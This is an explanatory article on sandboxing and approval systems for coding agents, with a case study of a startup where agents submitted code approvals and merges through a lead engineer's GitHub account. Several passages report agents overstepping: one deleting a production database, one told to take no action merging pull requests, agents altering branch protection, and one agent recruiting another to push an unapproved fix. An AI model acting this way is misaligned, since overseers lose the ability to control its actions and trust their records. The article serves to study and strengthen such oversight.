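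Copilot doesn't protect every credential. By default, its command-line tool lets sandboxed commands access the internet and read the settings of developers' tools, including tokens for package registries. Both permissions make installing packages easier, but together they could let a malicious package read a token and send it elsewhere, so users with valuable registry tokens should turn off at least one of them.

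A placeholder stops code from reading a credential but not from using it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database could have done so with a placeholder if the sandbox had allowed requests to Railway and the proxy had added the real token. A token without permission to delete storage would have helped. Teams should therefore decide what a credential permits before they decide how to hide it.

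The project itself can also be worth protecting, because an operating system sandbox usually gives the agent the real project folder, including any uncommitted work. Codex makes the version history read-only, so the destructive `make clean` would delete the current source files but leave the committed versions intact. Claude Code protects only certain files in the history folder, such as scripts that Git runs automatically.

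### A file that runs outside later

A sandbox restricts the commands an agent runs, but it doesn't restrict code the agent writes that someone later runs outside it. Suppose Ana's agent works in a strict sandbox with no network access or passwords, and edits the project's build file. The edit does nothing until Ana builds the program from her own terminal, when the new lines run with her full access.

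The makers of coding agents block the most direct routes out of the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't let commands change the agent's own settings, shell startup files or the scripts that Git runs automatically, even inside the project folder. Otherwise, a command could give itself more permissions or plant code for the harness to run outside the sandbox. Codex and Cursor protect similar files.

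They can't protect the build file, the tests or the program itself in this way, because the agent's job is to edit those files. Instead, the developer can either read the diff before running anything outside the sandbox, or run the builds and tests in a sandbox too. Reading the diff works best when the change is small, like the 20 lines from Ana's agent. For a change of several thousand lines, running the result in a container is more realistic. CI may also run the file, with whatever permissions the team has given CI.

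A user might exempt a project script from the sandbox, perhaps because the script needs a database. The agent can then edit the script inside the sandbox and run it outside, so the exemption covers whatever the agent writes in it. Anthropic recommends asking for approval each time such a script runs and reviewing the script then.

Despite these cases, most commands can still run within the limits without individual approval. Someone has to decide which sites the code can contact, what its credentials permit and when its files are ready to run elsewhere, but this takes far fewer decisions than approving every command.

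### What a strict sandbox prevents

A sandbox blocks some commands that the developer wanted to run. Monperrus produced a rough measure of this while studying whether the things his agents had learned by running commands were still true months later. He set out to rerun old commands and compare the output.

He took the candidates from Claude Code sessions on his laptop and counted only commands that ran a program, such as a script, a test suite or a compiler. Before running any, he removed those he couldn't repeat safely or fairly.

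| Group | Commands |
|---|---|
| Needed the network | 16,074 |
| Used a temporary folder that no longer existed | 2,747 |
| Acted on the system, such as by stopping a service | 932 |
| Ran in the background | 815 |
| Had incomplete recorded output | 229 |
| Remained | 18,067 |

If no command belonged to two groups, there were 38,864 candidates, and 41% of them needed the network.

Monperrus then ran a random sample of 400 of the remaining commands in a strict sandbox. The sandbox had no network access, and its file system was read-only except for some disposable temporary folders. The sandbox itself blocked 130 of the 400, or about a third. If that share holds for all 18,067, about 56% of the original candidates either needed the network or would have failed in the sandbox for some other reason.

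This is considerably worse than what most users would experience. The products in the table above let commands write to the project folder, and many of the 130 blocked commands may have needed only that access. Many of the network commands may only have downloaded packages, which Cursor's sandbox would allow. The count also leaves out commands that only display files, which work in almost any sandbox. OpenAI sampled 10,000 actions of all kinds by agents already working in a sandbox, and only 7% had to leave it. The share blocked for a given team depends on its projects and probably lies between the two figures.

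The type of limit matters as much as its strictness. Monperrus also tried running eight test suites in a looser version of his sandbox, which let them write to build and cache folders. Two couldn't run. One needed to write elsewhere in the project, which a Codex or Claude Code sandbox would allow, and the other used a build tool that couldn't start offline. Ana's team could fix the second kind of problem by installing the project's packages before turning off the network.

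Every blocked command gives the user a reason to weaken the sandbox. Docker commands, for example, don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so a user who needs them has to exempt them. The user can exempt all Docker commands with one short line, but each of them then runs with the user's full access. It takes slightly longer to exempt only the command that starts a test database, but this leaves the rest of the protection in place.

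### Run first, then keep or discard

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state, and rollback means returning to it. Together they can limit damage to files that the agent has to be able to change. Developers already do this by hand with version control, and OpenAI advises them to commit often while Codex works so that they can undo its changes in small steps. However, commits don't protect uncommitted work or a developer's local database, which is usually not in the repository.

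Caper, the approval system that Wu and colleagues built, takes a snapshot before every command.

1. Caper saves the state of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command with the network off and holds back the output.
3. It prepares a short report on the effects, such as files changed, credentials read and connections attempted.
4. A separate model compares the effects with what the user asked for.
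5. If the effects are acceptable, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

When the database migration also deleted three tables, the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Caper restored the database, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, without anyone having to find the destructive line in the build file.

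Observing a command's effects in a trial run also prevents many wrongful refusals. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks was paired with a harmless one that had the same request and command. Without a report of the effects, the model that judged the commands had little way to tell the two apart and blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. With the report, it blocked 1.0%, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. The trial run adds about half a second to an allowed command, and the model's decision typically takes another three seconds. Checking fifty commands would take about three minutes, compared with almost half an hour for a person using the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested.

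An earlier system, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of its own changes after each command and lets the agent decide whether to undo them. In the same 102 tasks, the agent undid something in 66. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Rollback worked well when the agent used it, but leaving the decision to the agent was a weakness because it often didn't recognize that it had just run the wrong command.

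A snapshot can restore only what it contains. If a command sends a request that changes records on an outside server, restoring the container doesn't change them back. Monperrus's agent created a real Telegram channel to see the service's reply, and restoring a snapshot of his laptop would not have removed it. Sometimes a second action, such as deleting the channel, can reverse the first if the service allows it, but people will still know what they have already read. Similarly, a team can replace a leaked password, but it can't retrieve the copy that someone else has.

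Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why YoloFS left harm in slightly more tasks than no approval at all on a second benchmark (21.2% compared with 19.7%). The difference could be due to chance, but the reasoning is sound, because an agent that notices its mistake after sending a credential can't take it back.

Caper avoids the problem by keeping the network off during the trial run and recording any attempt to connect. Tasks that need the network therefore need an exception. Wu and colleagues argue that downloads from a package registry are compatible with rollback, because the downloaded files disappear when Caper restores the container. Uploads, payments and emails can't be undone this way. If Ana's agent emails a customer a corrected invoice, the customer will still have the email even if she restores every file on her laptop. The system has to hold such actions until someone approves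 them, as GitHub's Agentic Workflows do with a requested pull request.

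## Review before merging when agents use people's accounts

A merge can also wait for someone's approval. When Ana's colleague approves the 20 lines, GitHub allows them to be merged into the shared branch and records that an account other than Ana's approved them. Months later, people who never saw the change may use that record to judge whether the company controls what goes into its software.

Many companies rely on separation of duties, dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. In an accounts department, one employee enters a payment and another releases it. In software, one person proposes a change and another accepts it, so a mistake or a fraud has to get past two people.

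Auditors can't watch every review, so they pick some changes and read the platform's record of each. For an approval, GitHub records the account, the time and the exact version of the code. Auditors treat this record as proof that a second person accepted the change, but it is proof only if just one person uses each account.

SOC 2 is an audit that companies use to show customers how they protect data. Under its change-management criterion, CC8.1, a company should authorize, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. As Manji explains in *Who Approved This?* (2026), the criterion does not itself require a second person to review each change. But if a company offers approval by a second person as its evidence, the auditor will check whether those approvals exist.

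Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads confidential financial documents for credit funds. The company chose this kind of evidence while preparing for a SOC 2 audit. By September 2026, its agents were also approving changes through people's accounts, so Manji reviewed the records to see what they could still prove.

### Seventy-one approvals at one startup

Bashi's engineering team consisted of Manji and two software engineers, all of whom used agents. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One coordinated the work and merged finished changes, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used Manji's account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the branch protection rules.

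The rules required approval from an account other than the author's. For a typical change, an engineer's agent wrote the code, and the pull request came from the engineer's account. Manji's session reviewed it, confirmed that the tests had passed and approved it from Manji's account. This met the rules because GitHub recorded two different accounts, whether or not either person had read the code.

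The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026. Manji associates 657 of them (83.6%) with agents. An explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author, appeared on 229 of these. The other 428 had no marker but came from Manji's account, which agents nearly always used. Of the 342 such pull requests that could be checked against saved transcripts, an agent had opened 330. The true total may be higher, because the engineers did not always mark their agents' work.

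The team began working under the approval rule on September 28, and nobody suspended it from October 3 on. From September 28 on, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests that the team later merged, and an agent submitted all 86 approvals.

The next table lists merges into the main branch from October 3 onward and shows whose approval each one depended on. It leaves out routine updates from a dependency bot.

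| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Manji's only, through an agent | An engineer's | 71 |
| Total | | 263 |

In 71 of the 263 merges (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried an agent marker, so agents had worked on both the change and its approval, although it looked like one person had checked another's work. By October 16, 43 of the 71 had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to test changes.

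Manji had made some of the decisions on the 71 changes and asked a session to submit them, and had left others to the session, but kept no record of which were which. The figures therefore don't show how many changes went in without a human decision. The other 192 merges don't prove that a person read the code. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided whether to post the review.

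### Preparing, deciding, submitting and merging

Behind a merged change are four separate acts, and Bashi's records cover them unevenly.

| Act | Records that establish it | What nobody can tell from them |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | Agent markers, and the transcript of the session that opened the pull request | How much of the code an agent wrote |
| Deciding to accept it | None | Whether Manji or an agent decided |
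| Submitting the approval | GitHub for the account, the transcript for the session | On whose decision |
| Merging | GitHub for the account, the transcript for the session or script | On whose instruction |

When people clicked the approval button themselves, the person who submitted the approval was nearly always the person who had made the decision, so the record of the click was good evidence of the decision, even if the person had read carelessly. Once an agent can click, the record shows only that someone or something with access to the account submitted an approval. Separation of duties depends on the decision, which is the only act Bashi has no record of.

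Merging has the same problem, though it matters less if the approval was sound. Manji's account made 317 of the 332 merges from September 28 on, again not counting the dependency bot's. Agents or their scripts carried out or scheduled 310 of the 317, and Manji found no command that explained the other seven.

The transcripts are only partial evidence, and Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days, so Manji had none from before September 14. They covered the whole period of the approval rule only because Manji did the study soon afterward. An auditor who asked in December about an approval from early October could see which account gave it, but probably not whether an agent had submitted it. Manji also had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so nobody knows how many of the engineers' 259 approvals were submitted by agents.

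The signed session record that Kainan and Hershman propose could preserve which session submitted an approval, but not who made the decision.

### Checking each merge again

Manji also tested whether each merge had followed the rule, without assuming that GitHub had enforced it. The check works from GitHub's records:

1. Find the last revision of the pull request before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that revision, from an account other than the author's, given before the merge. It counts only if it is that reviewer's latest verdict and nobody has dismissed it.
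3. Find the latest run of the required test on the same revision that started before the merge.
4. Confirm that this run succeeded and finished before the merge.
5. Pass the merge only if both the approval and the test qualify.

The exact revision matters because code can change after approval. If Ana's colleague approves 20 lines at noon and the agent adds three more five minutes later, nobody has approved those three. From September 28, GitHub's protection rules dismissed 106 approvals at Bashi for this reason, affecting a quarter of the pull requests. In 29 cases, the new commit only updated the branch from main. An engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort". The strict rule is still right, but it leads to many approvals that involve little thought.

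Timing matters because a test that passes ten minutes after a merge can't have prevented anything.

| Period and destination | Merges | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Up to September 27 | 391 | 103 |
| September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 |
| From October 3, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
| From October 3, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

Most of the early failures happened because administrators did not yet need an approval. From September 28 on, 24 merges failed the check. Seventeen of them happened while the team had deliberately suspended enforcement, nearly all during a recorded emergency. The team approved 13 of these afterward and never approved the other four. Four merges that week also lacked a passing test, because a script had misread the results. The other seven of the 24 went into working branches that the protection rules did not cover. Six of those belonged to one larger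 change, which passed the check before it entered the main branch.

The check is worth running regularly because it needs only about a thousand read-only requests for 786 pull requests, and it finds exactly the merges that a team might wrongly assume its settings had stopped. But all 71 merges with only an agent-submitted approval passed it. The check confirms that GitHub's rules worked as designed, but neither the rules nor the check identifies who was using Manji's account.

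The study covers one company with three engineers. Manji, its technical lead, did the study, directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and manages the two engineers who answered questions about their reviews. The period of unbroken enforcement lasted two weeks. No auditor has assessed the evidence, and outsiders can't inspect the private repository.

The finding about the 86 approvals is nonetheless fairly solid. Manji hand-checked a random sample of 15 matches between approvals and agents' commands, and all were correct. A company preparing for an audit also has little reason to invent a result like this. The 27% is much less useful elsewhere, because it depends on how one person chose to delegate. A team whose members never let agents approve anything would have a rate of zero, but its GitHub records would look the same.

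### Who reviews agents' changes on public projects

Public repositories offer much larger samples. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The table covers projects that had pull requests from both.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
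| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With a recorded review | 71.08% | 65.48% |
| Reviewed only by agents | 57.63% of those reviewed | 52.93% of those reviewed |
| Reviewed only by people | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| Reviewed by both | 34.29% | 21.86% |

People's own pull requests in the same projects had only agent reviewers nearly as often as agents' pull requests did, so the 57.63% is not evidence that agents' code in particular was neglected. People visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind. In the wider collection of 33,596 agents' pull requests, 61.38% had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some of those and merged them without commenting.

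About 26% of people's comments on pull requests written by agents were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. A reviewer may have read the code carefully before giving such an instruction, but could also give it without doing so.

The sample is also old. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida (2026) used 25,264 pull requests from the same sample, dated May to July 2025. At least three-quarters of the sample therefore comes from a time when agents were much weaker and fewer projects used them. The shares could have changed a lot since then.

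Raida found that a single person both reviewed the work and committed code in 78.9% of cases, while only 11.3% involved two or more people. Raida also counted people who merged or closed a pull request as participants, which probably explains why it found human involvement far more often than Duma and colleagues did. In both studies, two people seldom took part. If the only person involved had also asked the agent for the change, they were checking work done on their own instructions.

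Both studies identify agents mainly by account names and other visible signs. Duma and colleagues removed hundreds of comments from automated accounts that had looked like people's accounts, but an agent using a developer's ordinary account would be much harder to spot. Both studies would have counted the 71 approvals at Bashi as a person's, so the true share of human review could be lower than these figures suggest.

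### The case for ending mandatory human review

The strongest practical argument is volume. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that merges into Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. At five minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes a day would take more than 300 people working eight-hour days. Few companies merge that much, but any team whose agents write code faster than its members can read it has the same problem on a smaller scale.

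Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that requiring a person to review every change no longer makes sense. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. Teams review code to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep colleagues aware of changes.
2. Agents can now serve each of these purposes faster and at lower cost.
3. When agents also write the code, human reviewers fall behind and approve whatever looks right and passes the tests.
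4. Mandatory human review then delays the work and gives false assurance.
5. An independent agent should therefore review most changes, and people should handle those that are high-risk, legally regulated or new in design.

The third step fits the evidence on habitual approval of commands, although reading a diff is a different task. The second step is weaker. An agent can write a good explanation of Ana's date fix, but the knowledge spreads only if a colleague reads it, and a required review gives the colleague a reason to. Monperrus accepts that teams would need other ways to pass on informal knowledge, such as pair programming. He also calls agents' reviews deterministic, which is too strong because a language model can judge the same diff differently if it reviews it twice. The paper is a position paper and contains no new measurements.

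Some companies already work this way for part of their code. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a classifier to sort changes by risk. Low-risk changes, such as documentation, need no human approval if they pass the automated checks. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest need approval from two. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team members said they started with human review of everything and gradually reduced it over more than six months. People still review every change to the most critical parts.

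Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports the results Anthropic published when it began selling a similar system. From June to September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share it later reverted, or undid, fell by more than 40%. The lower share is encouraging, since careless review would probably raise it, but more bad changes may still have got in. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted 20% more changes in total. Reverts also include only faults that someone noticed, and the team had several other checks in place, so the figures don't establish the effect of replacing human reviewers. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes Anthropic's warning that the product may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

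*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes a similar system at Rewind, a company that backs up customers' data. The company's AI reviewer approved about 40% of pull requests. When people also reviewed a change it had approved, they agreed about 99% of the time, and none of its approvals had led to a revert or an incident. But North had only one week of trial data and one week of live use. At about 40 pull requests a day, a live week gives at most about 110 automatic approvals, so even with no reverts, the true revert rate could still be nearly 3%. As with commands, agreement would also be high if the people were hardly reading the changes.

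North repeats figures from the software company Intercom, which reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of those written by people. The figures compare who wrote the changes, not who reviewed them, and people may have kept the harder tasks for themselves. Intercom also observed that a person had approved every change behind its past outages, but this would be true of any company where people used to approve every change.

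### The case for keeping a human decision

When agents review other agents' changes, they may miss the same faults. Suppose two reviewing agents each miss one faulty change in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one faulty change in 100 gets past both, but if they miss the same ones, one in ten still does. Monperrus recognizes this problem and suggests using reviewers built on different models.

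In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes several agents that each look for one kind of problem and says they do not share biases or blind spots. Giving the agents separate tasks probably helps, but Clinton gives no measurements, and agents built on the same model could still misunderstand the same line of code.

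Reviewing agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which Monperrus concedes has no complete solution and doesn't affect human reviewers. This is a good reason to keep human reviewers for changes from strangers. It is a weaker reason to keep them for changes from a team's own agents, though those agents also read outside material.

A human reviewer may add information that isn't in the diff. One of Bashi's engineers ran an agent's new test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in CI. The other said that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the code, such as extreme input values, but added little when it meant only reading the diff. These are the best examples in Manji's study of review improving a change. But an agent could also run a test five times, so they don't show that only a person could have made these improvements. And a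 person who only checks the findings of review agents, as the first engineer often did, may never look at what the agents missed.

Clinton describes an agent that could investigate incidents but not change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent to push a fix, and a human review stopped the fix. This is only one incident, and tighter permissions might also have prevented it, but it shows that a person can catch agents working together in a way nobody planned for.

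The other main reason to keep a human reviewer is accountability. If a change makes a billing program send customers the wrong invoices, someone who had the authority to release that change has to answer for it. A company could put one reviewer's name on 500 changes a day, but she would take the blame without any real chance to refuse them. If a company wants a reviewer to be accountable, it has to limit her decisions to the number she can consider.

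Figures on teams' overall results don't settle the dispute. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request rose by 243% and the median review took more than five times as long. This could be evidence that AI-written code needs more human review, or that human reviewers can no longer keep up. The teams may also have changed in other ways.

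Those who want to end mandatory human review need to show that agents catch as many serious faults as people do on comparable changes. The cleanest method would be to assign similar changes at random to human or agent review and plant known faults in some of them. Clinton says that Anthropic's security team tries to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers, but gives no results. Supporters of human review need to show that people working at their usual speed stop faults that tests and agents have missed. Bashi's reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests under the approval rule, which shows that some reviews had an effect but not that they caught anything serious.

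The two sides are closer in practice than the title of Monperrus's paper suggests. He would keep people on high-risk and regulated changes, and few teams would insist that a principal engineer read every typo fix. Their disagreement is over how many changes are risky, which depends heavily on who or what sorts them. The Claude Code team relies mainly on a classifier, so a classifier mistake can also remove human review. Rewind uses fixed rules that always send changes to passwords, permissions and encryption to a person, regardless of the AI reviewer's output, though this will sometimes waste the person's time.

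### Separate identities for agents

A company should be able to tell from its records whether a person or an agent approved a change. It can start by giving agents their own accounts. GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) describes a small version of this, in which a release's list of changes names both Copilot and the developer who asked for the work.

Giving agents separate accounts is not enough, because their approvals may still count. Manji points out that on GitHub, the permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* therefore advises against relying only on the number of approvals. It recommends requiring approval from a code owner, who is responsible for that part of the code, and making sure every code owner is a person. Agents can still comment on pull requests.

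This works only if agents can't use the owners' logins. If Bashi had named Manji as code owner and changed nothing else, GitHub would still have accepted all 71 approvals. Rewind's safeguard, where an AI reviewer can approve an agent's pull request but a person must click to merge it, has a similar weakness. If an engineer's agent opens the pull request from the engineer's account, the system may treat it as the engineer's own work, and an agent with access to the account could also click to merge it.

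A team may prefer to let software approve some changes. When administrators allow Copilot to approve, GitHub lets them limit it to certain files and dismisses its approval if new commits arrive. An auditor can see that Copilot approved the change and judge whether that was acceptable, which is better than an approval under the name of a person who may never have seen it.

### A record of who decided

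For changes that need a human decision, Manji recommends that the person approve from an account that no agent can use. A note from the agent that "the lead agreed" is not independent evidence, because the agent could write it whether or not the lead did. A transcript of the session that prepared or merged the change is still useful for investigating mistakes, but the team has to save it before the harness deletes it.

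The team should also write down what an approval means. At Bashi, one engineer's approval meant that the engineer had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that anyone had read every line. That may be a reasonable standard, but an auditor or a customer would probably assume a closer review.

The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first correct a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged without the correction. GitHub doesn't act on the text of an approval, so a reviewer who wants something fixed before the merge should request changes instead.

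Clinton reports that Anthropic logs the reasons for each automatic approval and has people review a sample weighted toward risky changes. Sampling can reveal that the reviewing agents have started missing a whole class of bad changes, though it can't stop a particular one.

### Controls that agents can't change

Every change to Bashi's branch protection that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent's session. An agent could use the same account to approve a pull request and to suspend the rule requiring that approval. Some of the changes were part of a deliberate emergency procedure, but the account's access would have allowed them without one.

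Instructions did not reliably restrain agents. In August, a Bashi agent that had been told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Manji later counted 45 standing corrections to the agents' behavior, 35 of which existed only as text for later sessions to read. Removing administrator rights from the agents' accounts is a surer protection.

The protected controls should include the files that set what agents may approve. Anthropic's approval agent reads its policy from a file in the repository, so an agent able to merge a change to that file could widen its own authority. Rewind requires a person to approve any change to its policy file. Manji also recommends logging every change to branch protection and the reason for it, and running the merge check on a schedule for each branch.

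Most of these remedies are still proposals at Bashi. Its agents were still using Manji's account three days after the study ended, though the company planned to give them their own identities before its audit. Setting up those identities will take some work, and a team of three has few people to share the reviewing.

If Ana's agent opened the pull request from its own account instead of hers, GitHub could count Ana as the second person, and she could approve work she had requested. GitHub prevents this for its own coding agent by not counting the requester's approval toward the required number of approvals. Ana's team would need an equivalent rule for its other agents, so that her colleague still has to decide whether to approve the 20 lines.
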